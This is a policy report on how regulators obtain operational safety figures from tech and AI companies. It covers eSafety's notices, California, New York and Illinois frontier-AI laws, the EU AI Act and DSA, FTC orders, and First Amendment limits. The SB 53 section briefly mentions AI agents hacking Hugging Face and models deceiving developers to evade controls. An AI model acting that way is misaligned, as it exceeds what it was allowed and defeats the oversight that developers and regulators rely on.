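Apple had to report how many user reports of CSEA it had received and the median time its human moderators took to reach an outcome. It replied that it had not tracked this information during the period but was setting up a process to measure how long reports took to resolve. It said reports arrived through several channels, including its apps, dedicated email addresses, support line and shop staff. It also said that a person reviewed every report and that Apple resolved them as quickly as practicable.

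Google reported figures for several services but not for YouTube, its largest public video service. It said it did not have "readily available data" on how long YouTube's moderators took to deal with user reports or automated flags. It also did not report how long abuse material stayed up or what share YouTube removed before anyone could see it. Instead, Google said that YouTube's own tools found 99% of the CSEA material on the service, and that it removed most of this material within minutes of the tools flagging it.

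Neither of these claims replaces the missing figures. The 99% can only refer to material that YouTube eventually found, and it does not show how long a person who reported a video had to wait. Google could only make the claim about minutes if it had some record of when its tools flagged a video and when the video came down. eSafety had asked specifically about flags that a human moderator reviewed, so Google may have been unable to separate those from the rest. Still, "readily available" is a lower standard than the Act's "capable", because a company may be capable of working out a figure that nobody has worked out yet.

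Apple said it employed more than 500 content moderators but had no data for the other categories of safety staff. Google said it had no data for any category.

The other six companies supplied response times for at least some services, even when their records were poor. WhatsApp did not log which user report had led to which action, so it could only estimate its response time. It measured how long a report took once it had joined the queue for human review, then added 24 hours, the longest it assumed a report could take to reach the queue. The resulting estimate was 27 hours and 1 minute, of which only about three hours were measured.

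eSafety then named WhatsApp as the slowest service to respond to user reports. Apple and YouTube had supplied no figure, so they did not appear in the ranking. Something similar happened with the time that abuse material stayed online. Meta reported a median of 162 days for Facebook, which eSafety contrasted with one minute for Instagram, while YouTube had no entry to criticise. The published comparisons were harshest on companies that had measured something.

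eSafety did not ignore the gaps. The press release, eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*, put Apple and YouTube near the top, and Inman Grant said that companies were "seemingly turning a blind eye" to crimes on their services. One of the eight companies responded that eSafety had focused on metrics over performance, as reported in AAP's *Watchdog says tech giants still failing on child abuse*. But by April 2026 it had listed no action against Apple, and only the 2023 warning against Google.

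Apple's first missing figure was still missing when eSafety (2025) updated its summary of that round in November 2025. It is unclear whether Apple's new process has produced one since. eSafety's summaries of the next two rounds, *Periodic notice Report 2* and *Periodic notice Report 3*, describe safety improvements at Apple and YouTube but do not mention whether either company now supplies these figures.

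### Why the word "capable" rewards not measuring

Suppose a companion chatbot company's moderators take a median of nine days to deal with reports of self-harm. If the company records and discloses this figure, eSafety will publish it and newspapers will probably repeat it. If it records the figure but leaves the answer blank, it breaks the law and risks a penalty of A$825,000 or more. If it never recorded the times, it can probably reply that it has no figure without breaking the law, and it has saved the cost of keeping the records.

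Several things weaken the incentive not to measure. Companies that don't measure get criticised too, as Apple did. They also have their own reasons to measure, since a manager who doesn't know how long reports take can't decide how many moderators to hire. Six of the eight companies in the periodic round supplied response times, so most large companies evidently keep some record.

A court might also interpret "capable" strictly, though no judge has ruled on this yet. If a company has the raw timestamps, an engineer could probably calculate the median in a day or two, so a judge could well decide that the company was capable of answering. The incentive is therefore strongest for companies that keep no timestamps at all. These are most likely to be companies with few or no safety staff, the ones a regulator most needs to hear from.

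The timing of one-off notices makes the problem worse. Twitter's reporting period ended 22 days before eSafety sent the notice, so it was too late to start counting. The periodic notices gave companies time to start, because they arrived almost five months before the first reporting period ended.

### Advance notice and a duty to keep records

One remedy is to tell companies, before the reporting period starts, what they will have to report. eSafety could announce in December that companion services should record when each report arrives and when a moderator decides on it from 1 January, then ask in July for the median time between the two. The later rounds of the periodic notices already work this way, and some companies have adjusted their records as a result. For example, Meta and WhatsApp first gave their staff numbers as of 30 September 2024, because they only updated them quarterly,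 and said they would use the last day of the reporting period from then on.

eSafety could do much of this without a new law. Its softer requests for information already cover complaint numbers, and eSafety had sent 11 of them by April 2026. It could publish a standard list of figures and say that it will use the list in future notices. The weakness is that the word "capable" would still be there. A company that ignored the list would still lack the figures in July and could still say that it was not capable of providing them. To prevent this, Parliament would have to add that companies cannot rely on a gap in their records that they could reasonably have avoided.

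A duty to keep records would go further. The law would require a company to log when and how each misuse report arrived, what it was about, when a person first looked at it, what they decided and when, and what the company then did. From this log the company could work out how many reports it received, confirmed and never dealt with, and its median response time. WhatsApp could have matched its actions to the reports that prompted them, and Apple could have counted the reports made to its shop staff alongside the rest. A company that failed to keep the log would break the law even if it never received a notice, so it could no longer excuse missing figures by saying it had not tracked them.

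Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require a company to obtain or generate information as well as hand over what it already has. This would deal with an answer like YouTube's if the underlying records exist, but Ofcom can't obtain times that nobody recorded.

Keeping such a log should not cost much. Nomi, which has seven staff, confirmed four reports in three months across the categories eSafety asked about. It would also have had to log the reports it rejected, but a spreadsheet would probably have been enough. Large companies receive more reports, but they already use software to assign them to moderators, and that software usually records times.

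Privacy is a better objection. eSafety asked Apple what proportion of Australian users aged 13 to 17 had switched on Communication Safety, a feature that warns children about nude images. Apple replied that, to protect privacy, its systems did not let it determine those users' ages. It also collected usage data only from people who had opted in, and eSafety understood that few had. A broad duty to record whatever a regulator might want to know would push companies to collect more data about children and their private messages. The duty should therefore cover what companies do with reports, not what users do in general. Some useful figures, such as how often children ignore a warning, would still depend on users' consent.

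A list fixed in legislation would also go out of date, since nobody was asking about emotional dependence on chatbots when the Online Safety Act passed in 2021. It would be better for the law to set out the duty and let the regulator update the list, with enough notice for companies to change their systems. The September draft of the Digital Duty of Care law does part of this, since companies would know its list of complaint figures in advance. But the "to the extent" qualification might still let a company reply that it cannot answer if it had not recorded one of eSafety's other metrics.

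## Which laws already require figures from AI developers

Outside Australia, laws on AI rarely require developers to report operational metrics. Most require documents, such as a safety policy, and reports of serious incidents. The two main exceptions are a Californian law on companion chatbots, which requires one yearly count, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires response times and error rates. The EU designed the DSA for social networks, online shops and search engines, but in August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the services with the heaviest duties.

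### California's law on frontier developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that train the most powerful AI models. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than US$500 million in revenue the year before.

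Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Each time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. These documents may include test scores, but the law does not require any figure about how safely a service runs after release.

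The law also requires all frontier developers to report each "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Few events count as incidents under the law. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage, from a single event. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

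If a human stole a developer's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The state also decided that a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law mostly doesn't cover the harms eSafety asked companion companies about, such as sexual chats with children.

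The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to give the date the developer discovered the incident, although the 15-day deadline runs from that date. Unless Cal OES asks for the discovery date, the state can't tell whether a report arrived on time or how long the developer took to notice the incident.

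From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. It has opened a portal for incident reports, but the portal's page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, doesn't give a count of them. If the first total is zero, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, the definition was too narrow, or developers missed something. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law.

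The legislature's amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from US$10 million to US$1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them. The amendments also removed a requirement to publish risk assessments of models used internally, so Cal OES now receives confidential summaries instead.

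The law's supporters see it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, and that disclosures can fill the gap. It also says California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. But incident reports seem unlikely to provide much evidence, because the reporting threshold is so high and the form is so short.

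### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definitions of a frontier developer and a critical safety incident almost word for word.

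It is stricter about deadlines, penalties and fees. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did, so they can't extend the deadline by putting off a formal decision. The maximum penalty is US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. The penalty for failing to register is US$1,000 a day.

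New York's AI oversight office is new and small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). No one has been penalized because the law isn't in force yet, and the first yearly report on incidents is not due until 2028.

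The New York law could be more useful for operational metrics than California's because one clause says the office may consider adding reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. For example, the office could require large developers to publish the number of misuse reports they receive and their median response time, without waiting for the legislature. But the clause's examples are closer to paperwork, such as plans and information about what happened after an incident, and a developer might argue that figures on everyday misuse go beyond a law about catastrophic risk.

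Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), its law is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, required developers to publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. In that version, the audit covered the section on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries, but not the separate section on reporting incidents. An auditor therefore did not have to check whether a company had reported every incident it should have.

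### California's count of crisis referrals

SB 243, another California law, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services. Each operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a message that refers them to a service such as a suicide hotline. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post data from them on its website, according to Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

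The timing is sensible because the first reports will cover 2026, and companies knew about the duty before that year began. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators that they will need logs that can count referrals accurately. In Australia, a company that never kept a log can probably tell eSafety that it has no figure, but SB 243 requires operators to count referrals, so an operator that said it hadn't recorded them would be admitting a breach.

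But the count is hard to interpret. Suppose two services each report 5,000 referrals, and one has 100,000 users while the other has 10 million. The first made one referral for every 20 users and the second one for every 2,000, but readers wouldn't know this, because the law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have. Even if readers knew the number of users, they couldn't tell whether the first service had more users in distress, was better at detecting distress, or displayed the hotline number whenever anyone mentioned death. It is therefore unclear whether a higher count is better or worse.

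An earlier version of the bill would have produced better figures. According to a California Legislature analysis, it included two counts: how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts in users, and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. It also required regular independent audits. Only the second count would have measured the chatbot's own mistakes. The first would have been useful alongside the count of referrals, which stayed in the bill. If a service detected 8,000 expressions of suicidal thoughts and made 6,000 referrals, at least 2,000 of those expressions led to no referral.

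It is uncertain whether SB 243 covers general assistants. Its definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which ChatGPT arguably can. But the legislature's analysis contrasted general models such as ChatGPT with services marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI. People injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least US$1,000 per violation, but it would be difficult for a user to show that a wrong count had injured them. The law doesn't require any state agency to fine an operator that reports a wrong count.

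### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The documentation includes figures such as the number of parameters, the computing power used in training and the energy consumed. These figures describe how the company built the model and don't cover its users.

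Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The EU defines serious incidents far more broadly than California does. They include any death, serious harm to someone's health, or breach of laws protecting fundamental rights that an AI system led to, even indirectly.

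The Act says only that developers must report "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show that they comply, fills in the deadlines. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
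- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company then updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

One commitment in the Code comes close to requiring operational metrics. Signatories agree to record any patterns that seem connected to a serious incident, which can include aggregate data on near misses. But companies look for these patterns only after a serious incident, so the Code doesn't produce a regular series of comparable figures.

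Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can also request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. In principle it could ask OpenAI how long its staff take to respond to reports of dangerous misuse, because response times help show whether the company is reducing systemic risks. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they also apply to incomplete or misleading answers. Unlike eSafety, the Commission's AI Office has no duty to publish a summary, and confidentiality rules protect the answers, so the public might learn nothing from a request.

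### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require written answers from companies for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. This is the American measure most like a transparency notice, and it covered the makers of general assistants that eSafety left out.

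The subjects the FTC announced include how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, enforce age limits, and "measure, test, and monitor" harm before and after release. The list doesn't include counts of reports or response times, although the orders may cover them under these headings. Asking how a company measures harm is still useful, because a company that doesn't measure it has to say so.

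The public may wait years for the FTC's findings. The agency can't publish companies' trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and it usually reports its findings in a staff study that combines the answers. It sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published the study in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot study would appear in mid-2029. Character.AI received the FTC's order and eSafety's draft notice within about a week of each other, and eSafety published a summary of the company's answers six months later.

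The penalty for not answering is also weak. The statute set it at US$100 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars. It starts only 30 days after the FTC notifies the company that it missed the deadline. But the FTC can ask a court to order the company to answer.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The DSA is the only one of these laws that asks for something like a full set of operational metrics. Article 15 requires online services, other than small companies, to publish a report at least once a year. It must include:

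- the number of orders from authorities to remove illegal content, and the median time the company took to act on them
- for companies that store users' content, the number of notices about illegal content and the median time to act on those
- the number of complaints about the company's decisions, the median time it took to decide them, and how many decisions it reversed
- for automated moderation tools, indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error

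The largest services must report every six months, and the biggest platforms must also give the number of moderators for each official EU language. Since July 2025, companies have had to collect the data for a standard template, so readers can compare their figures. When eSafety asked the four companion companies about error rates, none gave a percentage, but European law routinely requires companies to report them.

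On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), making it the first AI chatbot with this status, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). The DSA's strictest rules apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), but for months it was unclear whether a service that writes answers instead of simply listing links counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it should. OpenAI must comply by the end of December.

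OpenAI's first report is due within two months after the duties start to apply, so by around the end of February 2027. It may contain less than one might hope, for two reasons.

First, the DSA assigns duties by type of service. Companies that store content for their users must report the median time they take to act on users' notices, and very large platforms must report the extra figures on moderators. Being a search engine does not by itself create either duty. But ChatGPT stores users' conversations and lets them share chats and custom chatbots, so the Commission could argue that parts of it are also a hosting service or a platform, and OpenAI could argue that they are not.

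Second, the Act defines content moderation as action against illegal or prohibited material that users provide. That includes a user's prompt or uploaded photo, but arguably not a chatbot's reply, which the company's own model wrote. On a narrow reading, OpenAI would have to publish an error rate for the tools that check prompts but not for those that check replies, the part of the service that most distinguishes a chatbot from a social network. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to stay open until the Commission has supervised the service for some months.

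Smaller chatbots aren't necessarily exempt. Character.AI's users publish characters for others to talk to, which makes the service look like an online platform whatever its size. If it is one, and the company is too big for the small-company exemption, it must already produce a yearly report with median times. Nomi's users can't share characters, and the company has seven staff, so it probably doesn't have to report anything.

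The Commission had authority over chatbots inside large platforms and search engines before it had authority over ChatGPT. In March 2024 it asked eight such services, including Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, how they managed the risks of generative AI. Two months later it ordered Microsoft to provide internal documents and data missing from its first response. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for a misleading verification badge, a poor advertising database and obstacles to researchers, not for the figures in X's reports.

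### The laws compared

The table leaves out many details, such as exemptions for trade secrets. The stricter duties in the three state laws on frontier models apply only to large developers.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must report | Trigger and deadline | Who receives it | What is published | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Framework, model reports, internal risk summaries, single incidents | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk. Summaries: every 3 months | Cal OES; for 24-hour cases, police or another authority | Framework and model reports. Incident totals go to the legislature from 2027 | US$1 million per violation |
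| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus registration | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk. Summaries: every 3 months | Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour cases, police or another authority | Framework, model reports, list of registered developers. Incident totals go to state leaders from 2028 | US$1 million, then US$3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | State emergency agency and attorney general; for 24-hour cases, police or another authority | Audit summary and redacted audit report | US$1 million, then US$3 million |
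| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | **Number of crisis referrals**, description of procedures | Yearly from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Data from the reports | Private lawsuits, at least US$1,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, risk assessments, single incidents | Incidents: 2 to 15 days under the Code. Other information on request | AI Office and, for incidents, national authorities where appropriate | Summary of training data | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
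| FTC orders | Seven named companies | Answers on companion chatbots | One-off, by the date in the order | FTC | Possibly a staff study | Several hundred dollars a day |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online services, except small companies | **Counts of notices and complaints, median times, error rates** | Yearly, or every 6 months for the largest | The public | The whole report | 6% of turnover |

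The penalties listed for Illinois come from a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, and the entry on the state's audits follows the May version of the bill.

### Why most of the laws ask for documents

Only two of the seven entries in the table, SB 243 and the DSA, clearly require figures about a running service. SB 243 requires a count without a denominator. The DSA is the only law that requires response times or error rates, and also the only one not written mainly with AI in mind. The hypothesis that AI laws mostly require documents and single incident reports therefore holds, although the FTC's questions could turn out to be an exception.

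There is a decent argument for the frontier laws' approach, because they deal with catastrophes, which are rare. If five developers had one catastrophe between them in ten years, a yearly rate would be uninformative, but a report within 72 hours might help the state limit the damage. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, also argues that transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

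That argument works less well for everyday misuse. The companies these laws cover also run chatbots with many millions of users, who presumably send in complaints every day. At that volume, counts and medians are meaningful, and a change from one half-year to the next could alert a regulator to a problem before anyone dies. The speed of change doesn't rule out figures either, because the time between a complaint and a decision means the same thing whichever model the company is running. SB 53's preamble calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law lets developers decide what most of their documents contain.

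Politics probably explains some of the gap. Both California bills originally required more, but the legislature amended them, and the amendments to SB 243 removed the most revealing figures. Companies also accept a required document more easily than a required number, because they can choose the document's wording.

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, outside checks on powerful models throughout their development, and wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most would need new legislation. Newsom has already signed laws to set up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and a register of AI auditors. The announcement doesn't mention complaint counts, response times or error rates. If the state's verifiers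 find that a developer has no such records, they will be in much the same position as eSafety was with Apple.

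## Legal limits on compelled disclosure

A company may have legal grounds for withholding a figure from a regulator even if it has already recorded it. In the United States, the main ground is free speech. Companies almost everywhere can also cite trade secrets, security and users' privacy, though these more often prevent a regulator from publishing a figure than from obtaining it.

### How American courts treat compelled disclosure

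The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies as well as people. It binds only American governments, so it applies to SB 53, SB 243 and the RAISE Act but not to eSafety or the European Commission.

Courts judge a compelled disclosure by one of three tests, and a government's chances depend heavily on which one the judge picks.

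The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state can make advertisers add factual, uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since accepted purposes other than preventing deception, and laws usually pass this test.

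The middle test, intermediate scrutiny, covers other commercial speech, which roughly means speech connected with a sale. The government must show that the disclosure directly advances a substantial public interest and doesn't demand more than necessary.

Courts apply strict scrutiny when a law makes someone express a particular noncommercial message. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

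### X Corp. v. Bonta

California's Assembly Bill 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and several other categories, provide any such definitions, and describe their policies on each category. They also had to report how many posts they flagged in each category, how many they acted on, how often people had viewed those posts, and how many appeals succeeded. Penalties could reach US$15,000 per violation per day.

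X Corp sued in September 2023. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to pause the law. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) wrote for the court that the reports would reveal a company's views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". For example, whether a post about election fraud is misinformation is a political question, and a company's answer doesn't become commercial speech just because it appears in a moderation policy. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the law could survive it.

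The court blocked the required counts along with the required definitions. The number of posts a company flags as extremism depends on what the company thinks extremism is, so the count reflects the same contested opinion. The court did not decide whether the other reporting requirements, including one to describe how a company responds to user reports, were constitutional.

### Why a count or a response time may fare better

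If a state asked a chatbot company how many user reports it received between January and June, and the median time from a report to a moderator's decision, the company could answer without taking a position on any political question. Smith distinguished a Texas law on similar grounds, noting that it asked platforms for "high-level statistics" about moderation without mentioning controversial topics.

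The legal risk also depends on the subject of the reports. Requiring a count of CSEA reports is fairly safe, since criminal law defines most of that material. Requiring a count of chatbot replies that "promote extremism" is close to what the Ninth Circuit blocked. Self-harm is probably in between, because almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't encourage suicide, but companies may disagree about when a dark story does so. A state could avoid this problem by asking how many reports users filed under "self-harm", because the users would have chosen the category.

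The best legal support for requiring companies to disclose figures comes from a case about drug prices, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report prices, costs, profits and the reasons for large price rises. Judge Koh, writing for the majority, read *X Corp. v. Bonta* as a case about compelled opinions. She treated the Oregon reports as commercial speech and found that the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea, dissenting in part, thought that Oregon couldn't make companies explain their pricing, but accepted that it could probably require them to report list prices, sales revenue and how long a drug had been on the market.

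He was less comfortable with cost figures because he thought that asking for them implied that only higher costs could justify a higher price. A regulator should therefore word its questions neutrally. For example, "How long did moderators take to decide?" is safer than "How many children did the chatbot harm?"

Koh also held that Oregon didn't have to prove that its law lowered drug prices, because the law's stated aim was to give buyers better information. This would help a state that required developers to disclose response times, since it would be hard to show that publishing them prevented a particular harm. But she noted that consumers' curiosity is generally not a strong enough reason by itself to compel disclosure, so a legislature should explain what users or regulators would do with the figures.

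This reasoning suggests that requirements to produce documents, which most AI laws impose, may be easier to challenge than requirements to disclose figures. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harm, because it forced them to give opinions on a controversial subject. SB 53's safety frameworks also call for judgement. However, a developer that assesses its own model is giving an opinion about its product, and a court may be more willing to let a state require that than opinions on which speech harms children.

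### The case against compelled figures

Some lawyers reject the distinction between facts and opinions. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, argues that mandatory disclosure is compelled speech. He also says that politicians like it because it looks like action and leaves companies to bear the costs. xAI filed a brief against the Oregon law, and Morgan endorses its warning that, if the law is valid, the government can demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting.

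But governments already require companies to disclose a great deal. Koh's examples include companies' reports on executive pay and medical device makers' reports of injuries, which the US Food and Drug Administration can publish. A count of misuse reports is quite similar to the injury reports. A legal rule broad enough to strike down a requirement to disclose that count would also put many of these older requirements in doubt.

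A better objection is that reporting can pressure companies to change what they allow. AEI quotes the argument that reports on particular categories push platforms to make special decisions about them "to please the regulators and enforcers who are watching them". Counts can have this effect. If a state published how many complaints about extremism a company had rejected, the company might start removing lawful posts to lower the number. Response times create less pressure because a company can decide faster without changing what it allows, though moderators in a hurry may make more mistakes.

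Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, calls the lenient *Zauderer* test "undertheorized and lightweight" and sees signs that the Supreme Court wants to treat all compelled corporate speech as commercial.

### Later rulings

In August 2026, federal judge John Cronan in Manhattan rejected X's free speech challenge to New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which closely resembles AB 587. According to Stempel (2026), Cronan found that the law required "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about moderation policies, a phrase from *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind judges in New York, so two similar laws have had opposite results. A challenge to the RAISE Act would probably start in the federal courts in New York, and a challenge to SB 53 in those in California.

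The first big case about an AI developer concerns California's AB 2013, which requires companies to post a summary of their training data on their websites. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, and a federal judge refused to pause the law in early March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI came closest to winning on its free speech argument. The judge applied intermediate scrutiny and noted that the law made companies inform the public directly rather than report to the government.

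xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides filed their main arguments between May and July 2026. California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as well. It also quotes a lawyer who opposes xAI's suit, Ben Rashkovich, as expecting the courts to side with California.

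The Supreme Court may settle the question through the Oregon case. The drug companies asked it to review the Ninth Circuit's decision, and on 22 June 2026 the justices invited the federal government to give its view. Morgan says the court hears roughly 70 to 75% of the cases in which it invites the government's view. A ruling would apply to reporting laws across the country.

| Law | What companies had to report | Test applied | Result so far |
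|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 587 | Definitions of contested categories, and counts for each | Strict | Blocked, September 2024 |
| California's children's design code | Assessments of harm to children | Strict | Blocked, August 2024 |
| Oregon's drug price law | Prices, costs, profits, reasons for price rises | Middle | Upheld, August 2025 |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Middle | Judge refused to pause it, March 2026 |
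| New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act | Content moderation policies | *Zauderer* | Challenge rejected, August 2026 |

None of these cases dealt with a response time or a simple count of user reports.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override a state law even if that law survives a free speech challenge. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump instead sought to limit those laws through an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, including any that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment.

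The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order can't override those laws itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal agency rule or a court ruling, and it is doubtful whether the FCC, which regulates telephone and broadcasting networks, has the authority to issue such a rule for AI models.

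After the order, New York finalised the RAISE Act and Illinois passed its own law. The order directed officials not to propose overriding state child safety laws. This exception may protect at least part of SB 243.

Companies can also argue that federal law overrides a state's reporting rules. X argued that AB 587 conflicted with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from many lawsuits over how they moderate content. The trial judge disagreed because AB 587 penalised companies for failing to report, not for their moderation decisions. The Ninth Circuit didn't rule on this argument.

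If a national standard required the same counts and response times everywhere, each company could keep one set of records and readers could compare companies. But if the standard required only documents and barred states from going further, no state could make companies report those figures.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that a company has kept from its competitors and that is valuable because they don't have it, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Since the Supreme Court decided *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984, American companies have been able to argue that a government that publishes their trade secrets has taken their property and owes them compensation.

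xAI made this argument too. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). As Weld (2026), in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*, reported, the judge found that xAI hadn't shown that the law would affect any trade secrets. The law asks only for a "high-level summary" and doesn't specify how detailed it must be, so a company may be able to comply without giving much away.

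Few operational metrics look like trade secrets. If a rival learned that a company took a median of nine days to deal with reports, it couldn't use the figure to build a better chatbot. The company might lose customers, but only because they learned that its service was poor.

User numbers are more sensitive because they show where a company is growing, and they are also the most common denominator. A regulator could publish the number of reports per 100,000 users and keep the number of users confidential. It would also have to withhold the total number of reports, since anyone who had both the total and the rate could work out the number of users.

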